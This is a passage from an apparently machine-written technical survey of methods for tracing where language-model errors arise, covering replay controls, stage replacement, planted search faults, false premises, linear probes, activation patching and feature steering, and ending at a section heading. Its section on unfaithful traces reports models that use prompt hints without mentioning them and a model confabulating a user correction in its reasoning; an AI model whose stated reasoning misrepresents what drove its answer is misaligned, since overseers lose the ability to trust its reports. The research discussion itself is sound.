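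Hu and colleagues conclude that the model usually had the knowledge and that the surrounding reasoning interfered with it. The "facts" here are mostly calculations. In one example, a model correctly lists the divisors of 220 smaller than 220, but gets 304 instead of 284 when it adds them. Asking for the same sum on its own would test whether the model can add eleven numbers, not whether it has stored a fact such as where someone was born.

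A more serious problem is that the study lacks a control for chance. Suppose a model gets each calculation right 98% of the time, regardless of context. In a trace with 50 calculations, it will make one mistake on average. If an evaluator asks it to redo that calculation, it will get it right 98% of the time. The procedure would then label almost every error "context-sensitive", even though context has no effect on the model.

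The missing control is to rerun the false step in context. The evaluator cuts the trace just before that step, lets the model continue from there perhaps 20 times, and counts how often it repeats the mistake. If it rarely does, the original error was a slip.

The rewritten question may also help the model. Hu and colleagues told the judge to include every condition the question needs and to test only the key fact or calculation. One example gives $a+b=5$ and $ab=6$ and asks for $a^2+b^2$. In the middle of a long solution, the model would have to decide that it needed this quantity and find the two values among the other things it had written. The model may also think at length about a standalone question when it gave the original step only one line, and thinking can help a model recall a fact as well as calculate.

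An evaluator can separate these effects by adding a third version, in which the rewritten question comes after the unfinished trace. These invented results show how to read the three together:

| Right when continuing the trace | Right when the question follows the trace | Right when the question stands alone | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | A chance slip |
| 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The model can do the step but needs someone to pose it clearly |
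| 5 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 | The earlier reasoning misleads the model |
| 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | The model lacks the fact or skill, or can't bring it out |

Only the third row supports the conclusion that Hu and colleagues draw, and their data can't distinguish it from the first two.

They do offer separate evidence that context can interfere. They had the large model add misleading but irrelevant conditions to math problems without changing the answers. Accuracy on easy word problems fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the Instruct model and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the Thinking model, and it fell by 6 to 8 points on two harder sets. This shows that distracting text in a question lowers accuracy. It is weaker evidence about text the model wrote itself, which is unlikely to contain distractions designed to mislead.

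### Replacing a stage and letting the model continue

Stage replacement shows whether correcting part of a trace would have changed the answer. The most developed example is *ClinHallu* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 7,031 questions about medical images from four existing datasets. Before giving its answer $\hat a$, a model must state in three labeled stages what the image shows ($\hat v$), what medical knowledge is relevant ($\hat k$), and how the two combine ($\hat r$). Each question also has a reference version of the stages, $v$, $k$ and $r$.

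If $G$ is the model and $x$ is the image with its question, the three replacements are

$$\text{Rep-V: } (\hat k,\hat r,\hat a)=G(x,v)$$
$$\text{Rep-K: } (\hat r,\hat a)=G(x,\hat v,k)$$
$$\text{Rep-VK: } (\hat r,\hat a)=G(x,v,k).$$

In Rep-V, the model receives a correct description of the image and writes everything else. In Rep-K, it keeps its own description but receives the correct knowledge. In Rep-VK, it receives both and only has to combine them.

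The same replacements make the error rates for each stage fairer. The judge grades the knowledge stage after Rep-V and the reasoning stage after Rep-VK, so a model doesn't lose marks for knowledge just because it misread the image. Averaged over the four datasets, two of the 11 models compare as follows:

| | Answers right | Errors in reading the image | Errors in knowledge | Errors in reasoning |
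|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

Gemini's errors are concentrated in reading the image, while the smaller and older Qwen model has trouble with all three stages.

An error in a stage does not always lead to a wrong answer, however. On the VQA-RAD dataset, another model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, made errors in 50.7% of its image descriptions but answered 70.9% of the questions correctly. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so for at least a fifth of the questions it had a faulty description and the right answer. The change in accuracy after a replacement is therefore better evidence about causes than the error rate. These are the average gains over all 11 models, in percentage points:

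| Dataset | Correct knowledge | Correct image description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA | 33.4 | 13.8 | 43.4 |
| MedFrameQA | 15.7 | 13.2 | 24.7 |
| PathVQA | 12.3 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
| VQA-RAD | 4.6 | 15.5 | 20.0 |

On MedXpertQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 24.7% of the questions correctly on its own. Giving it a correct image description raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, giving it the correct knowledge raised accuracy by 38.4, and giving it both raised accuracy by 50.6. A developer improving the model on such questions should probably start with its medical knowledge, although it misdescribes the images even more often than it gets the knowledge wrong.

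A net gain hides answers that got worse. On MedXpertQA, a correct image description fixed 42% of the wrong answers but made 22% of the right ones wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the models wrote their traces at a temperature of 0.7. As with isolation replay, the natural control is to let the model continue from its own unaltered stage and count how many answers change anyway.

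The reference stages may also help too much. One question shows an X-ray of a teenage athlete's hip and asks which muscle caused the injury. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported a fracture of the femoral neck (the top of the thigh bone) and answered "gluteus medius". The reference description places a detached fragment of bone just below a specific point on the pelvis, and the reference knowledge lists which muscle attaches to each point. With both in the prompt, the model only had to match the location to the muscle, and it correctly answered "rectus femoris". In such cases, some of the gain comes from giving the model facts already selected for their relevance, as well as from correcting its errors.

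Yang and colleagues present this case as a combined failure of sight and knowledge, because correcting the knowledge alone did not help. But they don't show what happened when they corrected only the image description. If that had been enough, the misreading would have been the whole cause.

Qwen models did most of the building and grading of the benchmark, and seven of the 11 tested models also belong to the Qwen family. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote the reference stages, and Qwen3.5-27B checked them and judged the results. A judge may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. The checks on the reference stages covered only their format and whether they supported the right answer, so a false description could pass if it supported that answer. Strong favoritism toward Qwen models seems unlikely, since Gemini had the lowest error rates. Two annotators with medical backgrounds also agreed with the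 judge on about 90% of the stage labels, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. But the remaining 10% is larger than most of the models' reasoning error rates, so small differences between those rates are hard to interpret.

Incomplete replies can also distort the figures. MedGemma-4B had a reasoning error rate of 61.7% on MedXpertQA, partly because it often failed to finish its trace after a replacement.

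The approach also applies to any system with distinct stages. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test the software that lets an assistant remember a user between conversations. The researchers check separately whether the system extracts the right information, updates it when things change and uses it correctly in answers. In one example, a user comes to like parrots, but the system stores a note that she dislikes them. An evaluator who saw only a later wrong answer about her tastes would not know whether the note or the answering model was at fault. The researchers found that errors tended to build up during extraction and updating, then carry through to the answers.

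### Planting a fault in a search

Some systems search in several rounds, using what they find in one round to decide what to look for next. A bad document in the first round can misdirect every later search. The log then contains several poor searches, and it may be hard to tell which one caused the error.

Grading a diagnosis requires knowing the true source of the error, so in *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) introduce an error themselves. They take a run that ended in the right answer, alter the result of one search, and let the system continue from there. If the new answer is wrong, they test whether several diagnostic methods can identify the altered search.

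In one example, the system had to name the president of the country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. Its searches originally found Indonesia, then East Timor, then the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers changed "East Timor" in the second result to "Chris Harrison", and the system's final answer was that the president's name wasn't available. Four methods each had to pick the search that caused the failure. One correctly picked the second, two picked the first, and one picked the third.

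These results are for faults in which one fact changes in an otherwise relevant document. Each figure is the share of failed runs in which the method identified the right search.

| Method | First search altered (91 runs) | Second altered (51 runs) | Third altered (35 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the first search whose results lack the final answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Have a judge model read the log | 43% | 49% | 57% |
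| Repair one search, keep the later ones | 88% | 59% | Not tested |
| Repair one search, redo the later ones | 92% | 14% | Not tested |

The first method's perfect score is worthless. Early searches normally don't contain the final answer, so it blamed the first search every time.

Both repair methods try the searches in order and stop at the first repair that restores the right answer. One method redoes everything from the repaired search onward. When the fault is in the second search, redoing everything from the first can also remove it, because the system searches again and the underlying documents are clean. The method then wrongly blames the first search. The other method keeps the later searches fixed, which avoids this mistake but can cause another, because those searches may still depend on the fault after its source has been repaired. An evaluator should therefore try repairing every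 search, even after one repair works, and compare the two methods.

More obvious faults, such as empty or irrelevant results, were no easier to diagnose. When the fault was in the second search, the judge model and the repair that kept later searches each found it in only 25% of failures. All these methods also had access to the right answer, which an engineer investigating a real failure may not have.

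The low scores may partly reflect a missing control, which Pothuru and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't resume runs without a fault to see how often the system fails by chance. About 18% of the runs with obvious faults failed. If 5% would have failed anyway, more than a quarter of those failures weren't caused by the planted fault, so no method could have traced them to it. The planted facts can also be less plausible than real mistakes, since few documents would give a person's name in place of a country's.

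### What models do with a false premise

In the same runs, the systems often recovered from a fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 still reached the right answer more than 80% of the time after an obvious fault. The systems recovered in about 70% of runs when a fact was changed in the first or second search, but in only 27% when it was changed in the third, perhaps because there was less searching left to do.

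Models also recover well from errors in their own reasoning, at least on problems they can solve. Von Recum and colleagues took correct reasoning traces from nine open models, inserted a false statement or a wrong step at one of five points, and let each model continue eight times. One false statement was that you can multiply any two-digit number by 9 by putting a 5 in front of it and subtracting 10. In most cases, the models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. Early insertions did more harm than late ones, and smaller models recovered less well. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seemed to help models recover.

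Rewording the trace without changing its meaning also lowered accuracy. The rewording tended to remove expressions of doubt. This matters for stage replacement because a reference stage differs from the model's own in style as well as content. Replacing a *correct* stage with another correct one would show how much style alone changes the answer.

Recovery is much less reliable on harder tasks. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted one step in traces that had led to right answers, cut the trace there and let the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B, the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose with the difficulty of the task:

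| Task | Usual accuracy | Wrong after one corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of corruption made much less difference. When the researchers changed numbers in a difficult arithmetic task, 64.5% of the continuations went wrong. Some might have gone wrong anyway, because a model that solves a hard problem once won't necessarily solve it again. But the wrong continuations reused more of the inserted words than those unaffected by the error, so the models were building on the error to some extent.

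*PHRBENCH* (2026) tests how models handle false premises in the prompt, which could come from another model or an earlier stage of a system. It contains 460 questions in science and programming, each with one true added statement and several false ones. For a question about which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point, one false statement is that branched molecules attract each other more strongly. Across 18 models, accuracy averaged 7.7 percentage points lower with false statements than with true ones. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%.

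Part of that difference may come from the true statements, which can be useful hints. The one about alcohols includes the fact that branching weakens the attraction, which is nearly the answer. Comparing the false version with the plain question would measure harm better.

The researchers also sorted the replies by what the model did with the false statement:

| | Accepted it | Worked around it | Corrected it |
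|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 55% | 4% |

When Qwen3-235B-A22B corrected the premise, it reached the right answer about two-thirds of the time, so it did both in 25% of its replies. The low figure for GPT-5.2 is harder to interpret because its replies averaged only 45 tokens, compared with 415 for the Qwen model. It may have rejected some of the false statements without writing this in its reply.

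### When the trace does not show the cause

The written steps may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer, although everything so far assumes a connection. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer, and there is good evidence that many traces don't. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which reasoning models that used a hint in the prompt mentioned it in only 1 to 20% of cases. In an evaluation of 12 open models, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on training method than on model size.

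*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes a test in which a small reasoning model was asked for a haiku about a quark while its internal state was altered to introduce the idea of antibiotics. The model wrote in its thinking that the user had first asked about a quark but then corrected the request to antibiotics, though the user had made no correction. An evaluator looking for the first false step would find this invented correction and might conclude that the model had misread the prompt. But the altered state, which appears nowhere in the text, caused the model to invent it.

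A trace can also leave out signs of error that are present in the model's internal activations. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether a trace was correct. Given a right trace and a wrong one, the probe correctly distinguished them about 95% of the time. Yet the models expressed almost as much confidence in their wrong traces (4.55 out of 5) as in their right ones (4.87).

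The best reply to this objection is that an intervention doesn't require the trace to be a complete record. If correcting a step changes the answer, and rerunning the model without the correction doesn't, then the text of that step affected the answer, whatever else happened inside the model. Jia and Mu make only this claim for their own test. Their results also suggest that written steps have the most influence on hard tasks, where an evaluator is most likely to need a diagnosis.

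They describe the traces on easy tasks as "decorative" because the model usually reached the right answer despite the corrupted step. This slightly overstates the result, since the original question was still in the prompt and the model could have detected the error and recalculated without stating the correction. In that case, it would still have been using the trace.

Isolation replay is more vulnerable to an unfaithful trace because it doesn't test whether the false step affected the answer. It is therefore better to start with a replacement, in which the evaluator corrects the suspect step and lets the model continue several times. The evaluator then asks the standalone question only if the answer improves. In the haiku case, a correction would probably have failed, since the model kept writing about the introduced topic even after a warning about the true one. Such a failure suggests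 that the cause lies outside the visible text.

Providers often hide the trace or show only a summary. Yu and colleagues point out that an evaluator can check the claims a summary includes but can't establish from it what happened in the steps it omits. If no error appears in a summary, the evaluator should record the result as "unknown" rather than "no error".

Some tests still work when a model's thinking is hidden. ClinHallu puts its reference stages in the prompt as completed steps, so it can test closed models such as Gemini 3 Flash. But the stages such a model writes on request are part of its reply and may differ from its hidden thinking. Search systems are easier to examine because their operator can usually record every query and every document retrieved. An engineer can then replace a suspect document and rerun the later searches without seeing the model's thinking.

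## Looking for the source of an error inside the model

If the cause of an error isn't in the prompt or the visible reasoning, a researcher with the model's weights can examine the computation that produced the answer. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token.

Output probabilities show how close the model came to giving the right answer. Linear probes show whether the activations contain information about the right answer, but the model may not use that information. To show that an activation affected the answer, a researcher has to change the activation, let the model continue and see whether the answer changes.

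### How probable the right answer was

A model that answers "Seoul" may have given "Daegu" a probability of 40% or one close to zero. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, measured such probabilities for short trivia questions in 18 open models of the Qwen and Llama families. Nine were tuned to follow instructions, and nine were "base" versions without that tuning.

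An answer can begin in several ways, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every first token that begins an accepted version of it. If $S$ is the set of those tokens, the total is

$$P_{\text{mass}}=\sum_{v\in S}P(v\mid\text{question}).$$

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that begin its accepted names, "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%), together have about half of the probability. But the most probable single token is "Mos" (31%), which begins a different answer, so software that always picks the most probable token will choose "Mos".

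Yeom and colleagues call an error a "commitment failure" if $P_{\text{mass}}$ was at least 0.2. These are the results for six of the tuned models, each of which answered 3,000 questions:

| Model | Wrong answers | Share with $P_{\text{mass}}\geq 0.2$ | Share that also began with a wrong token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% |
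| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% |

The study's main finding is that 16 to 47% of the tuned models' errors were commitment failures, and that this share rose with model size. The number of these errors also rose, from 401 in the smallest Llama model to 780 in the largest, so the share didn't rise only because other errors became rarer.

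However, most of these cases don't show that the model had the right answer. In about 80% of them, the reply began with a correct token and then went wrong, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". The probability on "Adam" may have been for Levine all along, as Yeom and colleagues acknowledge. The last column of the table excludes these cases, so its 3 to 10% is a better estimate. Even that may be too high, because a token like "St" or "C" can begin many other answers.

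Some of the errors may also be grading mistakes. The researchers counted a reply as wrong if it did not match an accepted answer. One of their examples of a wrong continuation is "George Washington Carver" where the answer is "George Washington". A program that looks for the accepted answer inside the reply would mark this as correct, so the replies that were actually marked wrong probably look different. Some could be right answers in a wording missing from the list of accepted answers, and larger models would probably produce more of those. Reading a hundred of the replies by hand would show how common such grading mistakes are.

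Yeom and colleagues attribute the pattern to instruction tuning, but tuning had little effect on how often these failures happened in the largest models. The rate was 41% for the tuned 72-billion-weight Qwen model and 42% for its base version, and 47% for the tuned 70-billion-weight Llama model and 40% for its base version. When an error began with a wrong token, that token's average probability rose with model size from 31% to 57% in the tuned Qwen models and from 33% to 49% in the tuned Llama models, but stayed near 30% in most of the base models. So tuning seems to make large models more confident in their wrong answers, which would explain why low confidence is such a poor warning sign.

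The abstract also suggests that the right answer loses because its probability is split among several wordings, as with Saint Basil's. This can't explain much in the larger tuned models. In the typical failure of Qwen3.5-9B, a single wording had about 98% of the right answer's probability. The right answer's total probability averaged about 26% in these failures, compared with 79% when the model answered correctly. Adding up the probabilities of the different wordings before choosing an answer corrected only about 2% of these errors in the two largest tuned models.

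The paper gives conflicting results for answers in full sentences. In the main text, the right answer had an average $P_{\text{mass}}$ of 0.77 when Qwen3.5-9B was about to name a wrong one. In the appendix, the right answer's $P_{\text{mass}}$ is described as near zero throughout.

An evaluator can avoid the problem of shared first tokens by calculating the probability of the whole answer. For "Daegu", this means multiplying the probability of "Dae" by the probability that "gu" follows it, which excludes cases where the model would complete "Dae" as "Daejeon".

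### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe takes a list of activations $h$, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to examples with known labels, such as right and wrong answers, and leaves the language model unchanged.

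Some errors can be detected this way before the model writes anything. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which a linear probe applied to the activations just after a trivia question predicted, better than chance, whether the answer would be right. Correctness was harder to predict for mathematical reasoning.

A linear probe can also compare possible answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used one to look for *hidden knowledge*, meaning facts that a model's activations reveal better than its output does. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones:

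$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

Researchers asked three open models, with seven to nine billion weights each, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered each question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the reference answer if it hadn't come up. They scored every answer with a linear probe and from the model's output, using either the answer's probability or the probability that the model would call it true.

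One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B scored the answers as follows:

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
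| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would nearly always write "BMW", but the linear probe ranked both correct answers highest. Both scores were below 0.5, however, so the probe would have rejected both answers if used as a yes-or-no test.

On average, $K$ was 40% higher with the linear probe than with the best score from the output, but the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the linear probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. An answer that never appears in that many attempts probably has a probability below about 0.3%, so asking again is unlikely to produce it.

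Using the linear probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

The comparison somewhat favors the linear probe, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 questions of the same kinds, while the output scores required no training. The probe could have learned that a product's name often contains its manufacturer's, which would favor "Volvo" even if the model had no information about buses. A researcher could measure this effect by training a second classifier on only the wording of the questions and answers.

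Hidden knowledge is a clear example of information that a linear probe can read but the model doesn't use, or doesn't use enough, when it answers. If a probe picks out "Daegu" as Bong Joon Ho's birthplace in a model that always answers "Seoul", the model has probably stored something about where he was born. The result doesn't show why that information didn't change the answer.

### Telling memory from supplied text

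When a prompt includes documents, it may be unclear whether an answer came from them or from the model's memory. Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish these two sources in three open models, each with seven or eight billion weights.

The researchers built the training examples from Wikipedia passages. For each name in a passage, they tested whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to read it. Each prompt ended with a cue for the name, and the linear probe read the activations as the model replied.

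On new passages, the linear probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Classifiers that read only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording of the passages revealed part of the answer.

A more serious problem is that the answer was in the prompt in every "supplied text" example and absent from every "memory" example. A linear probe could succeed by detecting whether the answer had already appeared, without detecting where the model got it. The researchers tested this with questions that the model could answer from memory, each paired with an unrelated passage that happened to contain the answer. The probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex classifier's score fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing. Some of the 0.96 therefore comes from this shortcut. Even the 0.72 is hard to interpret, since the model may sometimes have copied the answer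 from the unrelated passage.

Boer and colleagues also found that errors were more common when the model seemed to use the wrong source. They were up to 70% more common when it relied on an irrelevant passage for an answer it had in memory, and about 30% more common when it relied on memory for an answer it needed to take from the passage. But many errors happened even when the model seemed to use the right source.

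Each model needs its own linear probe, and often a new one after further training. Building these probes may be worth the effort for a company that wants to monitor thousands of answers as its model writes them. To investigate a single answer, it is easier to change the name in the document and ask again. If the answer changes to match, the model was using the document.

### Errors with graphs and tables

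Developers often convert a graph or table into text before they put it in a prompt, so a film's release date becomes "Conspiracy release_year 2001". Models sometimes answer wrongly even when this text contains the fact they need. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, using 5,000 questions about films.

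They measured how closely the activations for the answer resembled those for the supporting facts. If $h_t$ is the activation for token $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, and $g_i$ represents fact $i$, their alignment score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\,\cos(h_t,g_i),$$

where the cosine is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Wrong answers had lower scores on average. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward layers (another name for the MLPs) fail to take in the supplied facts, so the model falls back on its memory.

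The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between the score and whether the answer was right was only 0.15, so the score accounts for about 2% of the variation. The activations also come from near the end of the model, where the outputs of the feed-forward and attention layers are already mixed together, so the score can't show which of them failed. The researchers also used the right answer to choose the supporting facts. A wrong answer names something else, so it would probably resemble those facts less, whatever had caused the error. Li and colleagues describe their analysis as observational and suggest interventions as a next step.

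They also measured how much of the model's attention went to the few facts that link the question to the right answer. On questions that required two steps, this distinguished right from wrong answers better than alignment did:

| | High alignment | Low alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Attention concentrated on the linking facts | 36% wrong | 54% wrong |
| Attention spread more widely | 15% wrong | 18% wrong |

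Attention weights alone don't show that concentrated attention causes errors, because they don't show what information the model takes from a token or whether later layers use it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are not faithful explanations of a model's decisions. The same limitation applies to PRISM's attention maps. To test whether a pattern of attention matters, a researcher has to block it and see whether the answer changes.

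### Activation patching, step by step

*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used it to find where Google's Gemma 2 models look up facts. In their example, the model has to name a basketball player's team:

1. The researchers run a prompt about LeBron James, whom the model knows. It favors "Lakers". They save the activation at one layer for the last token of his name, "James".
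2. They run the same prompt with the name of a player the model doesn't know. It favors "Warriors".
3. They run the second prompt again, but when the model reaches the same layer at the last token of the name, they replace its activation with the saved one.
4. The model completes the run normally, and the researchers check how far its preference has moved towards "Lakers".

To measure the preference they use *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. If $d$ is the logit for "Lakers" minus the logit for "Warriors", the recovery is

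$$R=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{LeBron James}}}.$$

Suppose "Lakers" leads by 6 in the first run, trails by 2 in the second and leads by 4.5 after the swap. Then $R=4.5/6=0.75$. Without the swap, $R$ would have been $-2/6$, or about $-0.33$, so swapping this one activation restored most of the lead lost in the second run.

The researchers repeated the swap at other layers and positions, and also swapped the outputs of individual *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer. They found that early heads combine the parts of a name at the name's last token. Later heads extract the requested fact from there and move it to the end of the prompt, where the model generates its answer.

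A successful swap is strong evidence that the activation carries what the model needs to produce "Lakers". But the activation carries everything the model has computed about James, so the result doesn't show which part mattered. One useful control is to swap in the activation for a third player from another team and check that the answer changes to that team.

To diagnose an error, a researcher should compare two runs that differ as little as possible apart from the failure. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born, and it answers "Seoul" for "the director of *Parasite*" but correctly answers "Daegu" for "Bong Joon Ho". The researcher could copy the activation at the end of Bong's name in the correct run to the end of the film's title in the failed run. If the answer becomes "Daegu", the model can look up the birthplace from that position, and the problem was probably that it didn't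 identify the director there in time.

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed that factual recall can fail because the MLPs in the lower layers don't build up enough information about the subject, or because the attention heads in the upper layers don't pick out the right answer. Patching can help tell these failures apart. Replacing the activation that holds the information about the subject with the same activation from a successful run should help if that information is poor, but change little if it is already good. In the second case, the researcher can try swapping the outputs of the upper heads instead. Yu and colleagues caution that some of their evidence relies on an approximate way of translating activations into words, and that they studied only simple prompts.

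### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Replacing a whole activation changes many things at once. For finer control, researchers use a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks an activation $x$ down into a few *features* from a large set. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $a_j$, so that

$$x\approx b+\sum_j a_j d_j.$$

A researcher can then strengthen one feature by adding a multiple of its direction, $x_{\text{new}}=x+\alpha d_j$. This is called *steering*.

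Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on one of the two groups, and the best of them distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. For example, one feature was active on the film title *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

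Steering these features changed whether the model answered. Gemma 2 2B normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, it declined to answer a question about a famous player. Researchers at Anthropic later found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" feature only slightly reduced how often it declined, while removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights reduced this much more. This suggests that invented answers in this model come more from a missing "unknown" signal than from a false "known" one.

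The "unknown" feature also reduced how strongly fact-extracting heads attended to a name, even for known names. An error in this feature could therefore cause the model either to invent an answer about an unknown person or to fail to recall a stored fact about a known one.

These experiments used very strong steering, about twice the size of the activation itself, and the effects can be unpredictable. With no steering, the model wrote that a player called Leo Barnhorst was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it declined to answer, but at 500 it described him as "a professional soccer player".

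The experiments show that the features can produce or prevent an invented answer, but not how many ordinary hallucinations they cause. To attribute a particular error to a misfire, a researcher would have to find that the "known" feature was active, or the "unknown" feature inactive, on a name the model has no information about. Correcting that feature should then make the model decline to answer, while changing a random feature by the same amount should not.

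Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature related to uncertainty, which is active, for example, on news reports that a cause "remains under investigation". In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Gemma 2B, the feature's activation distinguished the two about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports more specific features. Some are active mainly when a model substitutes a wrong number, and others when it swaps one name for another. Such features could help sort errors by type, but a feature that accompanies an error does not necessarily cause it.

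### Tracing an error to words in the prompt

Another way to look for a cause is to find which words in the prompt trigger the wrong answer. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* gives the example of a prompt about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but OLMo-7B may write "Elton John", who was born in England. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely, because he wrote songs for the film.

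The association between a set of words $s$ in the prompt and a wrong answer $o$ is

$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ appears}\mid s\text{ is in the prompt})}{P(o\text{ appears})}.$$

To estimate how strongly the suspect words are associated with a wrong answer, the researchers keep those words, fill in the rest of the prompt at random many times, and count how often the same wrong answer appears. Methods that score each word using only the original prompt can pick out words that don't have this effect in other prompts. The researchers also found support for the associations in OLMo's training text.

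For the *Parasite* question, an evaluator could put "*Parasite*" and "city" into hundreds of otherwise random prompts. If the model outputs "Seoul" far more often than it does without those words, it associates them with "Seoul". The evaluator should still reword the original question without the suspect word, since a word can trigger an answer in random prompts without having caused this error.

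*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) combines this method with patching to map the competing associations at each layer. In one example, a model reads about a bass at a concert and answers that the bass is a fish. In another, the words "Elon" and "tech" lead a model to Elon Musk when the prompt is about the less famous Elon Ganor.

The researchers calculate what share of these associations' total strength comes from those that fit the context. This share had a correlation of −0.863 with the rate of hallucination. The strong correlation is not very surprising, because a model in which the wrong associations dominate is already leaning towards the wrong answer. Bhatia and colleagues also identify a "commitment layer", after which they consider the error irreversible. To establish that, they would need to show that swapping in correct activations after this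 layer no longer helps.

### Larger models and closed models

Most of this research used models with fewer than ten billion weights, and results varied even among these. The hidden-knowledge gap was four times as large for Gemma as for Llama, and steering affected Gemma 2 9B less than Gemma 2 2B. Yeom and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights and found that the reasons for failure changed with size. Split wordings mattered in small models, while a single wrong answer tended to dominate in large tuned models.

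It is therefore risky to assume that any particular feature, layer or percentage applies to a leading model of late 2026. General mechanisms may carry over better. Researchers have found similar familiarity features in Gemma, Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is good evidence that at least this mechanism isn't limited to small open models, though Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model.

Outsiders can't train linear probes on a closed model or swap its activations, because both require access to the model's internal state. They also can't repeat Yeom and colleagues' measurements unless the provider discloses the probabilities of possible first tokens. Only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do this work, as Anthropic did with Claude.

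An outsider can still trace associations, because this only requires sending many prompts and counting the answers. They can also use an open model to develop a hypothesis, such as that a model invents facts about people whose names it recognizes. They can then test it on the closed model by asking the same questions about famous, obscure and invented people. If the closed model declines to answer about the invented people but makes up birthplaces for the famous ones, its behavior fits the hypothesis, though its internal mechanism could still be different.

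## Combining the tests into one diagnosis and checking it by repair

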